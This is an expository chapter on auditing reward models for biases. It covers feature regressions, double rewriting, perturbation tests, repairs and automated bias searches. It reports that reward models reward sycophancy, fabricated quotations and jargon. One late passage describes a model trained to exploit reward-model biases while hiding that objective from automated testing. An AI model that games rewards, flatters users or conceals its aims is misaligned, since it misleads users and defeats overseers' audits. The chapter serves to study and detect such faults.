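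The later model agreed with people on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier one. The improvement hides some movement in the other direction:

| Earlier model | Later model | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

Training on HH-RLHF thus came with new errors on 8% of the pairs, or nearly 13,000. The bottom two rows add up to the 26% that the later model got wrong. The paper's abstract describes this 26% as a rate on pairs where AI labellers disagreed with people, but the body gives it as a share of the whole dataset, which fits the 74% agreement rate.

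For the last column, Revel and colleagues derived a preference from GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, giving priority to helpfulness when the two conflicted. The labels were tied on 73% of all pairs. The column's percentages must exclude these ties, because they average about 70%, and counting ties as disagreement would have limited agreement to 27%. On pairs where both reward models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward models. As with the AI arbitrators' check of HH-RLHF's test split, the human labels may be wrong or the models may share a bias.

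A further test used a small language model to reword a random 1% of the pairs, with the aim of preserving their meaning. The later model's agreement rate fell to 71%. Only changes in sentiment were significantly linked to new errors. When the rewording made a chosen response less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

All of these figures have two limitations. The later reward model had trained on the dataset used to test it, so *SEAL* is not a held-out audit, and the error rate on new pairs could be higher than 26%. The feature labels also come from an AI, GPT-4 Turbo. When two smaller language models relabelled 1% of the data, they largely agreed with it on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. For eloquence and sentiment, labels from different models were sometimes uncorrelated. The coefficient for eloquence therefore applies to what GPT-4 Turbo rates as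 eloquent, and another judge might rate the same responses differently.

### Finding the features automatically

An auditor who lists the features in advance can miss an important one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built a method that finds the features from the response pairs. They applied it to human choices rather than reward scores, so it supplies the first of the two regressions.

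The method begins with a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents a response so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's captures how they differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a set of features and then reconstructs the input from them. "Sparse" means that only a few features can be active at a time. The network has 32 features for a whole dataset, and about four are active for an average pair. Because it must reconstruct many different pairs from so few features, it learns differences that recur, and these often correspond to something a person would recognise, such as one response using emojis.

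A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the responses differ. To check the description, another language model uses it to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and they advise reading examples before relying on a description.

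Finally, they run a logistic regression of people's choices on each feature separately, controlling for the difference in length. They apply the whole procedure to seven preference datasets after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, so the results provide little evidence about how much people value correctness.

The features predict choices reasonably well overall. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a random pair in which A won gets a higher prediction for A than a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on votes from Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so most of what the reward model had learned about the HH-RLHF choices lay outside the features. An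 audit that found no mismatch on these features could still miss large errors on that dataset.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The method separates a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the responses in its pairs, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response people choose. A single regression conflates the two. The distinction matters because people can only reveal a preference about a feature that varies. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the difference in politeness is always zero and no regression can estimate its coefficient. An audit on those pairs would never detect that a reward model gives politeness far too much or too little weight.

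The features an auditor can test depend heavily on how the responses were generated, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies come from many models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the reply engages with the question. Community Alignment used a single model instructed to write four replies with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in content, such as whether a reply mentions the environment or offers practical steps. An auditor could use Community Alignment to test how a reward model treats environmental advice, but PRISM would be better for testing how it treats evasive answers.

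Finding the measurable preferences doesn't require human labels, so a developer can check whether the responses vary in the right ways before paying people to compare them, and write new responses if they don't.

Many measurable features don't matter much to people. In the preprint, Movva and colleagues list 22 features with reliable descriptions for Arena, but only seven significantly predicted votes. The table gives some of the effects they found across datasets. Each is the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it, rather than the other response, has the feature, at equal length.

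| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
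| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Arena voters strongly favour an informal tone, but on PRISM it is the most disliked of the 12 general features that Movva and colleagues compared. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often train a reward model on several datasets together, so its coefficient for jokes may match neither group's preferences. Whether this mismatch is an inclusion or exclusion error depends on whose choices the auditor uses as the standard, so the human regression should use people and prompts similar to those the final system will encounter.

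### Preferences that a developer may not want

The largest effect on Arena was that voters disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the rejected response had usually refused a toxic request, while the chosen one often supplied unsafe content. Voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions, and this effect remained after controlling for refusal.

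A reward model that accurately reproduces the voters' dislike of refusals would pass the comparison of coefficients. The regression can only detect departures from people's choices, so a developer who thinks those choices are unsafe needs another standard.

Movva and colleagues used the safety part of RewardBench 2 as that standard. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Arena votes, and it scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the benchmark. This is stronger evidence than a regression coefficient, because they changed the labels and observed the effect on the reward model. However, some of the improvement would count as error on a held-out test against the original votes.

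On Community Alignment, by contrast, raters probably disliked mentions of sustainability because they were irrelevant. In the examples, people had asked for ideas for formal clothes or help building a website, and the rejected reply brought up the environment anyway. Hostility to environmentalism seems unlikely to be the main reason, since about three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. An auditor can test for this by running the regressions separately on prompts where the topic is relevant, if the dataset has enough of them.

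### When correlated features trade places

Longer responses usually contain more detail, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one feature to the other. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to the score for each standard deviation of detail and nothing for length, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. If the auditor records only length, its coefficient per standard deviation will be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, even though length has no effect on the score.

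Adding detail to the regression solves the problem only if the labels for detail are accurate. Suppose a language model labels detail, and half the variation in its labels is random error. The regression then gives length a coefficient of about 0.24 and detail about 0.15, so length appears to matter more even though it has no effect. More pairs would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the bias.

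*SEAL* is open to both problems. Length is not among its 19 features, so some of the effect it attributes to eloquence may be due to length. Its coefficient for coherence is negative, which is odd because GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87% of chosen responses and 80% of rejected ones as coherent. The reward model may really penalise coherence, or the analysis may have attributed the benefit of coherence to features that tend to accompany it, such as helpfulness. Revel and colleagues checked for overlap and dropped any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5, meaning that the other features explained more than 80% of its variation. This rule removes near-duplicates, but a correlation of 0.8 between two features gives a factor of only 2.8. Movva and colleagues mostly control for length alone, so the effect they report for a feature includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany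 it. They state that their features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them.

Comparing people with the reward model removes part of this problem. If both gave the same weight to detail and no weight to length, both regressions would give length the same misleading coefficient, and the auditor would correctly find no difference. A clear difference between the coefficients that a change of scale can't explain is therefore good evidence that the reward model and people weigh something differently. But the feature responsible may be a correlated or unlabelled one. To find out whether length itself raises the score, the auditor has to change the length of a response and keep everything else the same.

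## Experiments that change one feature at a time

Two versions of a response that differ in a single feature, such as length, form a counterfactual pair. The reward model scores both, and only that feature can explain a difference between the scores.

A difference in scores shows that the reward model is sensitive to length, but this isn't an error if people respond to length in the same way. So the auditor also asks people to choose between the two versions. Suppose the reward model scores the longer version higher in 70 of 100 pairs. If people choose the longer version in only 40, the reward model overvalues length (an inclusion error). If they choose it in 90, the reward model undervalues length (an exclusion error). If they choose it in about 70, the reward model has no systematic error on length, although it may still disagree with people about individual pairs.

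### Editors that change too much

The main objection to these experiments is that edits change more than the intended feature. A simple program can put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer, but making an answer more flattering or less technical takes judgement, so auditors usually ask a language model to do it. The language model tends to tidy up other parts of the answer too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how misleading it can be to compare a text with its rewrite. They tested whether a film review scores differently if it begins with a vowel, which should hardly matter. One review, to which they had added many typing errors, began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two makes the opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points.

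Their solution is to rewrite the text twice, discard the original, and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again. Both rewrites have correct spelling and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero.

In symbols, let g be the part of the score that depends on the feature and h the part that depends on the editor's unintended changes, e. The two rewrites score g(0) + h(e₁) and g(1) + h(e₂), so their difference is

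g(1) − g(0) + h(e₂) − h(e₁).

Over many responses, the last two terms cancel if the editor makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions. The formula also requires that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under these two assumptions.

They then took the reviews that began with a vowel and added typing errors to a growing share of the words. The estimate from a single rewrite and a simple comparison of average scores both became increasingly negative, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. An auditor can check a new editor the same way, by planting a misleading correlation in the data and seeing whether the estimate moves.

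For several leading reward models, double rewriting produced much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing the average scores of long and short responses. Some of the apparent effect of length was therefore due to other differences between the long and short responses. One of these models, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct a length bias and other faults in an earlier model. By the double-rewriting estimates, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

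Double rewriting doesn't help when the unwanted change reverses along with the feature. An editor who lengthens a response will probably add detail and then remove it when shortening the response again. The two rewrites then differ in both length and detail, and planting a correlation wouldn't reveal the problem. The experiment measures the feature that the instructions produce, which may not be quite the one the auditor had in mind. Reber and colleagues advise reading the rewrites and adjusting the instructions, but they accept that judging the quality of a counterfactual is ultimately subjective.

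The average can also hide differences between responses. Adding a feature to responses that lack it may change the score by more or less than removing it from responses that have it, so the auditor should estimate the two effects separately. Because the method involves no human choices, it measures only how sensitive the reward model's score is to the feature.

### Comparing the edits with human choices

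Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting and then asked people to judge the pairs. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology.

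For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to increase the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. Three people compared the last two versions, and the majority decided the label. Raters recruited online judged four of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise.

The study tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. It also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often a model chose the version with more of it (the "skew") and how often the model's choice differed from the majority's. They call the second figure "miscalibration", though it doesn't measure the calibration of predicted probabilities. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the reward models and features.

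The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Both are inclusion errors. For lists, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. An auditor who had measured only the reward models would have concluded that structure was the worst of the three biases.

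The disagreement rate combines systematic and random error, and the gap in skew helps separate them. On jargon, the reward models and people disagreed on slightly more than half the pairs. If they had disagreed on exactly 50%, a gap of 26.6 points would mean that only the reward models chose the jargon on about 38% of pairs and only people chose it on about 12%. The errors therefore lean clearly towards jargon. On sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs but chose the flattering version about as often as people did, so their errors did not lean towards flattery overall. The three judges, however, chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

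Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, from which one can work out how often the raters were unanimous:

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous pairs | Share unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 | 57% |
| Structure | 95 | 40 | 42% |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 | 32% |
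| Sycophancy | 85 | 19 | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 14 | 16% |

Three raters choosing between two responses by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. The raters could also call a pair a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but the labels for length and sycophancy still look very noisy. The vagueness labels are the most consistent, but those raters were researchers who knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague version.

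The jargon pairs also show the limits of double rewriting. One instruction asked for terminology suited to a technically proficient audience, and the other for simple language that a non-expert could easily understand. The two versions may therefore differ in both vocabulary and how well they explain things. People do dislike the technical version, but this may partly reflect a preference for clearer explanations.

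To find where the errors came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response used lists, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. So the training data slightly favored jargon, although people usually rejected it in the edited pairs. A likely explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary responses, and a reward model trained on them can learn to reward the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that raters notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses.

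### Perturbations that should make no difference

Human labels are expensive, and some edits don't seem to require new ones. For example, adding a random username to the end of a prompt should not change which response is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical test on this idea. It applies ten perturbations to pairs whose better response is already labelled. Five alter the prompt by adding emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five alter the responses by swapping in synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it.

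For each pair, the auditor records the reward model's confidence in the labelled response (its Bradley-Terry probability of winning) before and after the perturbation. Let d be the confidence before minus the confidence after, so that a positive d is a fall. Using paired differences removes most of the variation between easy and hard pairs. The test statistic is

t = mean(d) / (s / √N),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of pairs.

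The next step is a sign-flip permutation test. If the perturbation had no effect, a fall of 3 points on a given pair would be as likely as a rise of 3 points. The auditor therefore gives each difference a random sign, recalculates t, and repeats this B times. If c of the B recalculated values are at least as large as the original t, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). If there are ten pairs and confidence fell on all of them, only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns gives a t that large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't need the differences to be normally distributed, which they often aren't, but it does assume that they would be symmetric around zero if the perturbation had no effect.

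If none of ten perturbations had any effect, an auditor who ran an independent test of each at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Zang and colleagues limit false alarms with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The standard procedure sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 10, and accepts the first k results as real. This keeps the expected share of false results among those accepted below 5%. Their version also loosens the threshold for a group of perturbations, such as those applied to prompts, if real effects seem common in that group.

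Zang and colleagues declare a reward model unsuitable only if the test result is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user chooses. The effect size is e = mean(d) / s, so t = e√N. The margin is needed because, with 10,000 pairs, even an effect size of 0.05, which may be too small to matter, gives a highly significant t = 5. Significance is needed because a larger effect could easily be chance when there are few pairs. For example, an effect size of 0.5 with nine pairs gives only t = 1.5.

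The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the fall across pairs, so it can be large even when the fall is small. If confidence falls by an average of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size is 2. If it falls by an average of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40, the effect size is only 0.25. An auditor should also report the average fall in percentage points.

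Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on five kinds of pair from the RM-Bench benchmark and concluded that 21 were unsuitable on the chat pairs. Their detailed results show a significant fall for 22 models on at least one perturbation, and for 15 on both prompt and response perturbations, so the count depends somewhat on the rule for calling a model unsuitable. It also depends on the margin required, since only nine models had a significant effect size above 0.5. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

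Translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, and synonyms did so in 20. These results are hard to interpret because they show error only if the edits leave people's choices unchanged. Zang and colleagues describe the altered responses as equivalent in meaning, but they also write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core of the response". If an edit blurs the difference between a good answer and a bad one, a reward model should become less confident. People would need to judge the altered pairs to establish whether this happened. The results for a random web link (13 models) and a random username (12 models) are better evidence of error, since it's hard to see why either should affect anyone's choice.

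The verdicts also depend on which response pairs are used. Lengthening the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 4 models on RM-Bench's chat pairs, but of 20 on those from the original RewardBench. The test flags only falls in confidence, so a model can pass despite reacting strongly to formatting. Adding Markdown to the RM-Bench chat responses made the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 considerably more confident in the labelled response (effect size −0.49), which counts as a pass. The results may still matter in practice, as reward models with larger falls also tended to train weaker policies under perturbation.

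### Correct answers as the standard

Another way to avoid using human labels is to edit answers to questions with known solutions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way: three from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and DeBERTa, an older and much weaker model.

The experiment on length used school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote a correct answer of about 170 words and an incorrect one of about 180, then padded the correct answer to about 480 words without changing its conclusion. The reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one as often with the padding as without it.

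To test for overconfidence, they compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. The penalty for hedging is how much less often the reward model prefers a correct answer to a plainly stated incorrect one when the correct answer is hedged. To test for sycophancy, they added the user's suggestion to the question and counted how often the reward model accepted a wrong suggestion. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggestion.

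| Reward model | Prefers correct answer | Prefers padded correct answer | Penalty for hedging | Accepts user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

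DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards longer answers. It does no better than guessing when the answers are similar in length, but usually picks the correct one once it is padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the AllenAI model's accuracy falls by 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. However, they compared the original answer with only one rewrite, so some of the drop may come from other changes the language model made when it added the padding.

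The hedging test is cleaner because the only change is a fixed phrase. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged incorrect one, and a plain incorrect answer last. In most of the tests, the models preferred a plain incorrect answer to a hedged incorrect one. But Movva and colleagues found that raters in HH-RLHF also disliked expressions of uncertainty, so a reward model might have learned the penalty from human choices. In that case, the penalty would be an error if the standard is correctness, but possibly not if the standard is what people choose.

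A reward model's accuracy should not depend on answer order, whatever people's tastes. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. On mathematics, it ranged from 7.6 points for Skywork Llama 8B to 27.7 points for DeBERTa. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was 0.8 points for Skywork Llama 8B. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, the same model's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

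Their evidence on model-specific style comes from correlations rather than edits. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how much more probable each was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this measure of style with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the responses were unedited, these correlations may arise only because certain styles accompany better or worse content.

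### Repairs that test a diagnosis

If a reward model makes mistakes because it overvalues jargon, reducing the weight it gives to jargon should make it agree with people more often. Auditors can therefore use a fix to test their explanation of the mistakes, provided they measure the model's agreement with people as well as how much it rewards the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their reward models through further training. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original choice as the label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, with some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena added for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

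| Feature | Change in how often reward models choose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

After retraining, the reward models chose responses with each added feature less often, as expected, because those responses were always the wrong answer in the new pairs. The change in the models' disagreement with people is more informative. Disagreement fell clearly for vagueness and jargon, which supports the diagnosis that the models had overvalued both. For length, the interval is too wide to tell whether disagreement fell. The models had already matched people well on structure, and retraining probably overcorrected.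 Average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

The repair doesn't prove that the imbalance in the training data caused the original error. Several hundred examples that penalise jargon would probably lower a reward model's preference for it, wherever that preference came from. A more direct test would remove the imbalance from the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

Fein and colleagues repaired their reward models without any training, by altering the internal state that the last layer turns into a score. They collected the internal states for answers with a feature and for otherwise similar answers without it, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents the feature. They then replaced each internal state h with

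h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If the last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum, w·h, the score changes by −(p·h)(w·p). The factor w·p is the same for every response, so the repair works like a fixed price per unit of the feature. It can't charge more in some contexts than in others.

This worked well for hedging, reducing the penalty from between 9 and 31 points to between −3.6 and 1.8. It also largely removed the effect of padding in three of the four newer models. The AllenAI model's preference for the padded correct answer rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise answers. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so most of its apparent skill on padded answers had come from their length. The results for answer order were mixed. DeBERTa's variation on mathematics dropped from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork Llama 8B's stayed about the same.

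Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that the repaired models are no worse than the originals within a margin of 5 points, but that margin is generous, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The length repair also carried over to new material. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the AllenAI model it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, which fits the diagnosis that this model had undervalued long answers, so aiming for a correlation of zero would have moved it in the wrong direction.

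Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence when it had identified the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. Removing only half of each direction left the correlation for Skywork Llama 8B at 0.35.

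The repair did not work well for sycophancy. On one set of questions, Skywork Qwen 8B accepted wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the repair and 16.0% after it. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it also accepted correct suggestions less often, down from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the repair, up from 75.6% to 88.7%. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with a user who is wrong seem to lie along much the same direction, so a fixed penalty on agreement reduces both. Fein and colleagues also class model-specific style as hard to repair, because they think it is too closely tied to content for a simple correction.

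## Searching for errors nobody has listed

An auditor can use edited pairs to test whether a reward model overvalues length, but only if the auditor has thought to check for it. Fein and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found both familiar problems and new ones, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers.

Rare errors are also easy to miss in an overall agreement rate. If a feature appears in 1% of held-out pairs and the reward model misranks all of those pairs, the agreement rate falls by at most 1 percentage point, which is less than the standard error of a test on 1,000 pairs. A regression can't detect an error tied to a feature that never varies in the data, and some features may not appear at all until training pushes a policy towards them.

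To search for unlisted errors, auditors can have a language model guess at features and test each guess, or they can score every possible reply of a limited kind and study the ranking.

### Proposing features and testing them

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the guessing in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They count a feature as a bias if adding it to responses raises the reward model's score on average, but an AI judge usually prefers the versions without it. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, from the same family as the model that led RewardBench 2.

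The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dreams and conspiracy theories. A language model writes user prompts on the topic, six other language models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that the high-scoring ones tend to have. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them, so the language model looks for what makes answers bad, which steers it towards features that people might dislike.

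The search starts with 64 features. To test one, a language model adds it to existing responses, with instructions to change nothing else, and the reward model scores both versions. The search drops up to 40% of the features, starting with those that raise the score least. The judge is the main expense, so the search uses it only after this first cut. It then drops up to 30% more, starting with those the judge rates highest. From the rest, it keeps the 16 that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge.

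In each of the next four rounds, a language model writes four variations on each surviving feature. The search then selects from the old and new features together, using the same rules as before. By the end, it has tried 64 + 4 × 16 × 4 = 320 features and kept at most 10.

Wang and colleagues compared an edited response with its unedited original, the design that gave a misleading result in the experiment with film reviews and opening vowels. As a safeguard, they used three language models as editors in the final tests and required the effect to hold for at least two. They took the median of the three p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 (the number of candidates) and required the result to be below 0.01. This protects against one editor's quirks, but not against an unintended change that all three make.

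### What the search found

The 17 candidates came from seven of the 20 topics, and ten of the candidates passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of those ten, with ranges across the three editors.

| Topic | Added feature | Average rise in score | Judge prefers edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
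| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from an official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The AI's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| The AI's consciousness | Short explanations in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21% to 57% |

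The spacing result is the strangest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1.2 predicts that people will choose the triple-spaced version 77% of the time. Another AI checked a sample of the original responses and found no triple spacing, so a regression on those responses could not have exposed the error.

The effect also depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues added triple spaces to responses on all 20 topics, the average change in score ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, with increases for 13 topics and decreases for seven. The average across topics was only 0.07, so an auditor who tested spacing on a mixture of prompts would probably have concluded that it made no difference.

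The reward model scored replies with fabricated details higher on average, which is a more familiar worry. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper published a correction to a poll, and the assistant originally replies that it can't provide information about specific articles. The edited reply adds that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said the claim was false.

Some of these effects may arise partly because the reward model gives a refusal a higher score when any text at all follows it. Several of the original responses are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a 13-word suggestion to see a professional makes that reply more than three times as long, even though the editors had instructions to keep the length about the same. An auditor could check by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead and comparing the rise in score.

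Wang and colleagues also caution that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because it would rarely write anything like a triple-spaced answer. Their prompts are synthetic, and they tested only one family of reward models.

In a related search, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and reduced them to six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining three reward models to resist such cues improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model as its own adversary to find its errors, also without a hand-written list of features.

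### Several rounds or one large batch

The repeated rounds are worthwhile only if they find more than a single large batch of guesses would. Wang and colleagues compared five rounds, three rounds and one round, trying 320 features in each case.

Their measure rewards strong biases but discounts near-duplicates. It first removes features that the judge likes more than a chosen threshold, then sorts the rest by their effect on the reward model's score. With R(Aᵢ) as the effect of feature i, the total is

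the sum over i of R(Aᵢ) × (1 − the highest similarity between i and any feature above it in the list).

The similarities come from a language model's text embeddings. Suppose a search finds two features with effects of 2 and 1.5. The total is 2 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 2.15 if their descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, and 3.2 if the similarity is 0.2.

Five rounds did best, followed by three and then one. However, Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced features that passed the final filter. They describe the trend as roughly consistent across topics but say that firm conclusions would require more runs.

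### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

When a search returns ten errors, the auditor doesn't know how many it missed. The auditor can estimate this by planting errors and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds 14 of 20 planted errors, its recall is 70%, at least for errors like the planted ones.

Wang and colleagues planted a bias toward each of three features that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge. Whenever a response had the feature, they added a fixed bonus to its reward model score and subtracted the same amount from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

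The language model could still propose the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But if the scores contain almost no information about the feature, the language model must be proposing it for some other reason, perhaps because stock openings are a well-known fault of chatbots. It could therefore do much worse on an error that nobody has written about.

Recall was highest when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many did not. Each condition had only ten trials, so the estimates are rough. Eight successes in ten would be consistent with a true recall from 49% to 94%. The test also covered only the first step of the search, in which the language model proposes features. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems fair, but the 13 topics without a finding could still have rarer ones.

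A stricter test would put the error into the reward model's training data, since a learned bias may be less regular than a fixed bonus. This should be practical, because experiments on formatting show that biased data can significantly bias a reward model even when it makes up less than 1% of the training data.

Planted errors can also show when a method misses an error that is there. Anthropic has released a language model that it trained to exploit reward model biases and that hides this objective from automated testing. Simple methods that use only the model's outputs failed to uncover the objective. An auditor who didn't know it was there could have taken the same result as a sign that nothing was wrong.

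### Errors that the judge shares

Wang and colleagues' search keeps a feature only if the judge rates it as undesirable, so it discards anything that the judge and the reward model both overvalue. Flattery is a likely example, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including an earlier Claude model, chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

The judge may also penalize things that people don't mind. It usually rejected replies that suggested professional help to users who asked about a conspiracy theory. Some users would find that suggestion condescending and others considerate, and the judge's verdicts don't show which reaction is more common.

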